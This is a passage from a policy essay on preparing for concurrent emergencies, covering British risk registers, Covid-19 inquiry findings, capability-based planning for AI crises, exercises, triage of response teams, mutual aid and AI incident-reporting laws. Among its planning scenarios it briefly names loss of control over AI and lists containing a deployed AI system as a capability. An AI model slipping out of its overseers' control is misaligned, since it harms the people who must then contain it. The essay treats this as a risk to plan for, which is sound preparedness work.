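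Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that such attackers are harder to deter, and that this is one reason to prepare to respond. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* goes further, arguing that genetically engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because victims could neither detect them nor trace them. This is too strong a claim about all states, because a government planning an attack cannot be sure that no defector or intercepted message will reveal it. But the Soviet Union, which had much to lose from exposure, ran a secret weapons programme for decades after signing the treaty that banned it. This is stronger evidence about whether a state would build such weapons than about whether it would use them.

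In the same conversation, Sherwood-Randall says that changing an adversary's calculations requires every part of the plan, and she doubts that Congress could easily pass it as one law. Parts of the plan can still save lives on their own. For example, a good respirator makes a nurse safer even if the government can't trace the attacker.

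## Planning for several emergencies at once

A hospital, a power company and a public health office can each have a sound emergency plan and still fail together if the plans rely on the same people. Suppose a country has 400 soldiers trained to drive supply lorries. Its plan for a cyberattack on fuel companies uses 300 of them, and its plan for an outbreak uses 250. Officials who check one plan at a time will find enough drivers for each. If both emergencies happen in the same month, the country needs 550 drivers and is 150 short.

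### What a risk register leaves out

Governments often decide what to prepare for using a risk register, which ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and potential harm. A register that lists only single events leaves out the additional harm that emergencies can cause when they interact.

Britain's register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an older guide to the assessment's method. To qualify, a risk needed a credible possibility of happening within two years, which generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable to it. Officials noted which risks shared a cause or made each other worse, but scored only single events.

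A likelihood floor would be a poor way to filter combinations of emergencies. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Suppose each of the 87 has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a given year, independently of the others, and lasts one calendar month. The chance that two particular emergencies share a month is then about 1 in 480,000 a year, far below the floor. But 87 risks make 3,741 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair coincides is about 0.8 percent a year. Officials who tested the pairs one by one would discard all of them, including the minority that would compound.

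The 2026 register covers the next two years for attacks and the next five for other risks, because malicious threats change faster and long-range forecasts of them are less reliable. However, training specialists or building a laboratory can take longer than two years, so a threat may enter the register too late for anyone to prepare. The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, which means a long-term challenge rather than a sudden event, though officials must now consider how chronic risks worsen sudden ones.

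Britain also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of essential services. This helps when the cause is unexpected, but it also makes it easier to double count stockpiles and teams, because the same ones appear in many plans.

### The influenza plan that met Covid-19

Britain's 2019 assessment included two main scenarios for a new human disease, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. In one, pandemic influenza made 32.8 million people ill and killed 820,000. In the other, an emerging infectious disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003 and assumed that basic contact tracing would control it. They had no scenario in which a new disease other than influenza spread as widely as pandemic influenza, so they did not consider what contact tracing on that scale would require.

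When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the UK government had one pandemic strategy, from 2011, which it had never properly tested. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it.

Ranking influenza first was reasonable, and the inquiry still considers it the greatest pandemic risk. The mistake was using one scenario to represent all pandemics. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to work through several scenarios. Limited capacity would be a bigger problem in planning for simultaneous emergencies, because there are far more possible combinations to consider.

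The inquiry also criticised the assessments for focusing on single emergencies. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in July 2019 that the assessment method did not adequately capture how one risk could amplify another. Officials had also not assessed the side effects of a lockdown. Lockdown was partly responsible for a 25 percent fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020.

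In 2021, the government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. The academy's *Building resilience* recommends putting less weight on likelihood, exploring how risks depend on one another, and considering a range of scenarios. The academy reports that the government adopted many of its recommendations for the next assessment, but the inquiry found no apparent reference to interconnected risks in that assessment.

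Change has been slow since then. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a July progress report from the Cabinet Office, says a review of the method will consider multiple scenarios, with changes from 2027. Officials were also about to receive a digital tool that makes it easier to identify the effects of concurrent risks.

### Starting from what a government must be able to do

In capability-based planning, a government works out what it would need to be able to do across many possible emergencies, without first deciding which is most likely. Defence planners have used this method for decades. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to four kinds of AI crisis: biological threats, cyber threats, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power.

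The researchers first choose scenarios along axes they declare in advance. For cyber threats, the axes are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether a human approves the decisive action. Three axes with two options each give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. This is meant to avoid the bias of an earlier American list of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. The choice of axes can still introduce bias, but others can see that choice and object to it.

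The researchers then take each capability, such as cutting off access to an AI system, and ask three yes-or-no questions about it in each scenario:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

They also rate its effectiveness (E) and its externalities (X), the costs and harms of using it, from 1 to 3. A capability passes their "no-regret" rule in a scenario if

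$$\text{Applicable} = \text{yes}, \quad E \ge 2, \quad X \le 2$$

Its score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

In a hypothetical example, criminals use a commercial AI service to attack hospitals, and the government considers shutting the service down. The shutdown is applicable, and it might rate 2 for effectiveness, because the criminals could switch to another model, and 2 for externalities, because other customers would lose the service. With those ratings, it passes. If hospitals needed the same service to read emergency scans, the externalities rating might rise to 3, and the shutdown would no longer pass.

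The rule can label a capability "no-regret" even if it does severe harm in some scenarios, because the score counts the scenarios in which the capability helps at acceptable cost but subtracts nothing for the harmful ones.

In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves. They present the results as an illustration. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing an AI system already in use.

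They suggest that a government could act before agreeing on a strategy, because most rules gave similar rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the rules but one accept a partly effective capability and so should produce similar rankings. The one rule that requires a decisive effect produced a different ranking.

Existing institutions partly covered the biological and cyber scenarios. The team examined every combination of a capability and a scenario, and counted those in which the government would need the capability but could not use it without preparation. These made up 38 percent of combinations for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber threats, compared with 62 percent for loss of control. The difference is plausible, since countries already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres.

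### Adding a joint scenario

Mengesha and colleagues rate each scenario separately, so their results could be too optimistic about a cyberattack during an outbreak. A joint scenario would need a stricter test, in which a capability counts as deployable only if the government could use it while it was already in use for another emergency. The 400 lorry drivers are deployable in the fuel scenario or the outbreak scenario alone, but not when both happen together.

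Raters would also have to stop following the paper's convention of assuming, when they judge one capability, that the next step in the response works. For example, someone rating outbreak detection would assume that hospitals can treat the patients it finds. This makes detection easier to judge on its own, but if ransomware has closed hospital beds, the assumption hides how one emergency worsens the other.

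Rating every pair of scenarios would take too long. Rating 65 capabilities against 28 single scenarios takes 1,820 ratings, while rating them against all 378 pairs would take 24,570. A government could instead choose a few pairs that draw on the same people, such as hospital ransomware and an outbreak. If a capability is available in each scenario alone but not in both together, planners have counted it twice.

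Britain already has a process that could include this test. The government assesses its 23 response capabilities against its worst-case scenarios, and in 2026 it set up a team to challenge the results for the first time.

### What exercises have found

Exercises can reveal double counting that planners miss on paper. In 2025, Los Angeles held a series of exercises about a cyberattack on power systems whose effects spread to water, hospitals, transport and finance. HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide*, by two emergency management consultants, one of whom worked on the series, describes what participants learned. Many agencies rely on their IT staff to reprogram emergency radios, but those staff would be needed elsewhere in a widespread cyberattack. School closures could also keep parents away from work.

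The series left one question open: "Who has final authority when lifelines compete?" Referring the decision upwards did not settle it, because power, water, communications and transport all depend on each other and several authorities have overlapping powers.

The consultants also found that many sectors no longer have a way to work without computers. They describe a real ransomware attack during which a surprising number of younger health workers walked out because they had to use paper records. The article gives no figures for this, and consultants who sell exercises have an interest in finding problems. But a city can easily check whether its police officers know how to reprogram a radio.

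American health organisations held a larger exercise on July 21 and 22, 2026. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* calls it the first national tabletop exercise designed specifically for the sector. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency without acting it out. On average, over 500 people took part in the eight-hour exercise, which included discussion of losing shared login systems and outside suppliers.

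Participants exchanged contacts and learned where to report problems and ask for help. They also connected the computer failure to patient care, supplies and legal decisions. These findings come from the organisers, who had not finished their formal analysis and planned to review a public report in November. In early feedback, participants said the exercise was useful, but this cannot show whether their hospitals would have kept patients safe.

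Health-ISAC, which co-sponsored the exercise and helps health organisations share information about threats, has separately pointed out that cyber and physical security teams coordinate poorly. It recommends that they train together.

Some exercises combine emergencies. Los Angeles County's *2026 Annual Medical & Health Exercise (AMHE) Key Information for Early Planning* describes one planned for November 19, in which hospitals would receive casualties from a drone attack and face a power outage. Britain's Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, involved national and local government over three main days. Its full report is due this winter. No published account of these exercises describes a cyberattack and a biological attack happening together, though governments may have rehearsed that combination in secret.

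A joint exercise could also measure the interaction effect. Two similar groups of hospitals would work through the same outbreak, and the organisers would take away one group's computers halfway through. A third group would lose its computers without an outbreak. The organisers would then compare how many patients each group failed to treat in time.

### Deciding who gets help first

Under Britain's lead department model, the department that handles a subject in normal times also leads the response to an emergency. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing this model for emergencies that affect the whole system of government, and having the Cabinet Office lead preparations for them. The Cabinet Office says it has strengthened its role in such emergencies, but in July 2026 it still described the model as an established way of working.

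Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which takes little effort and saves time. They cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that the networks that responded to the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and Covid-19 formed only after each crisis had begun. But if two types of crisis happen at once, their leads will have equal claims on the same staff, so somebody also needs the authority to choose between them.

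Whoever assigns response teams needs a rule for deciding which emergency to handle first. Suppose one specialist team must restore both a hospital network and a laboratory reporting system. The hospital network takes ten days to restore, and two people die each day it is down. The laboratory system takes two days, and one person dies each day it is down. If the team starts with the hospital, 20 people die from the hospital outage and 12 from the laboratory outage, for a total of 32. If the team starts with the laboratory system, 2 people die from the laboratory outage and 24 from the hospital outage, for a total of 26.

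Total harm is lowest when the team starts with the job with the highest ratio of daily harm to days of work. That ratio is 0.5 for the laboratory and 0.2 for the hospital. The rule relies on estimates that may be very poor in the first days, and it can leave a large job waiting indefinitely if small ones keep arriving. Officials therefore need to review the order often and limit how long anyone waits. They also need contracts or legal powers in advance, because a government usually can't order a private response firm to leave a paying client.

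### Mutual aid and reserve staff

Under mutual aid agreements, organisations or regions lend each other people and equipment. Suppose ten regions each have a 10 percent chance of an emergency in a given month, and each emergency needs 20 extra staff. If every region kept its own reserve, they would need 200 people in total. A shared pool of 60 would be enough in about 99 percent of months, as long as the emergencies were independent. But if an outbreak or a faulty update hit all ten regions at once, the pool would supply only 30 percent of the staff they needed.

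Mutual aid works well for local attacks but badly when one cause affects many places at once. Other countries can fill part of the gap if they are not dealing with the same emergency. In Exercise Polaris II, the World Health Organization simulated matching countries' requests for extra staff with what its partners had available, including the Red Cross, charities and universities.

Reserve lists also tend to overstate how many people will be available. Suppose a health service has 1,000 people on its list, but 400 of them already work in hospitals that would need them during an outbreak. If 15 percent of the other 600 are ill, only 510 are available. Retired staff and students are less likely to be needed elsewhere, but they need regular training and access to current computer systems. Firms that offer priority help after a cyberattack can also promise it to more clients than they can help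 at once, so companies that pay for it should ask how many others have bought the same promise.

### What incident-reporting laws can contribute

Prompt reports can help officials recognize that separate incidents are part of a larger problem. California's law on advanced AI has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

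The deadline matters most when harm is growing. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows more than thirteenfold in 15 days, but by about 70 percent in 72 hours. First reports filed under the shorter deadline would be less complete, so developers would have to correct them later.

These laws cover AI developers, who see only part of what happens. A hospital hit by ransomware reports the attack under other rules, if at all, and may not know whether the attackers used AI. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that attackers have used it. Officials would have to combine developers' reports with those from hospitals, utilities and incident response firms to notice that attacks were overlapping.

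Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws also assume the recipient can work out the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. If an office receives a report on Friday evening and has nobody to act on it, a shorter reporting deadline makes no difference.

### Monitoring accumulating harm

Even prompt reports of serious incidents would miss damage that builds up through many small ones. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies, each monitoring one sector and sharing data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A central body would oversee the development of the most advanced AI. This division makes sense because a health regulator understands hospital capacity better than a national AI office would.

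Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of indicators open, but the table suggests some, based on the ways in which attacks can compound.

| Indicator | What a rise could warn of | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responders' time in use | Long waits for the next victims | Response firms, government teams |
| Average time to restore a service | Weakening ability to recover | Utilities, insurers |
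| Serious flaws still unrepaired | Many successful attacks at once | Software suppliers, security agencies |
| Organisations dependent on one supplier | Failures from a common cause | Sector regulators |
| Share of hospital beds and staff in use | Little room for an outbreak | Health services |

Recovery time may be the most useful of these. Researchers who study abrupt changes in ecosystems and the climate look for slower recovery from small disturbances, which can signal that a threshold is near. Responders' delays behave similarly. In the one-team queue model, the time to resolve an attack doubles as the team goes from 80 to 90 percent busy. But recovery can also slow for harmless reasons, such as companies checking their systems more carefully before reconnecting them.

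False alarms would be a problem with any set of indicators. If 20 indicators each gave a false alarm in 2 percent of weeks, independently, there would be at least one false alarm in about a third of weeks. Officials would soon stop paying attention. If they acted only when at least three indicators gave alarms in the same week, they would respond to a false alarm about once every three years, but they might miss a crisis that began in a single sector.

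The network would also need data from before autumn 2026 as a baseline. Response firms and utilities may be reluctant to share such figures, which reveal weaknesses to customers and attackers. Regulators could ask for weekly totals without victims' names, including the number of requests for help each firm turned down.
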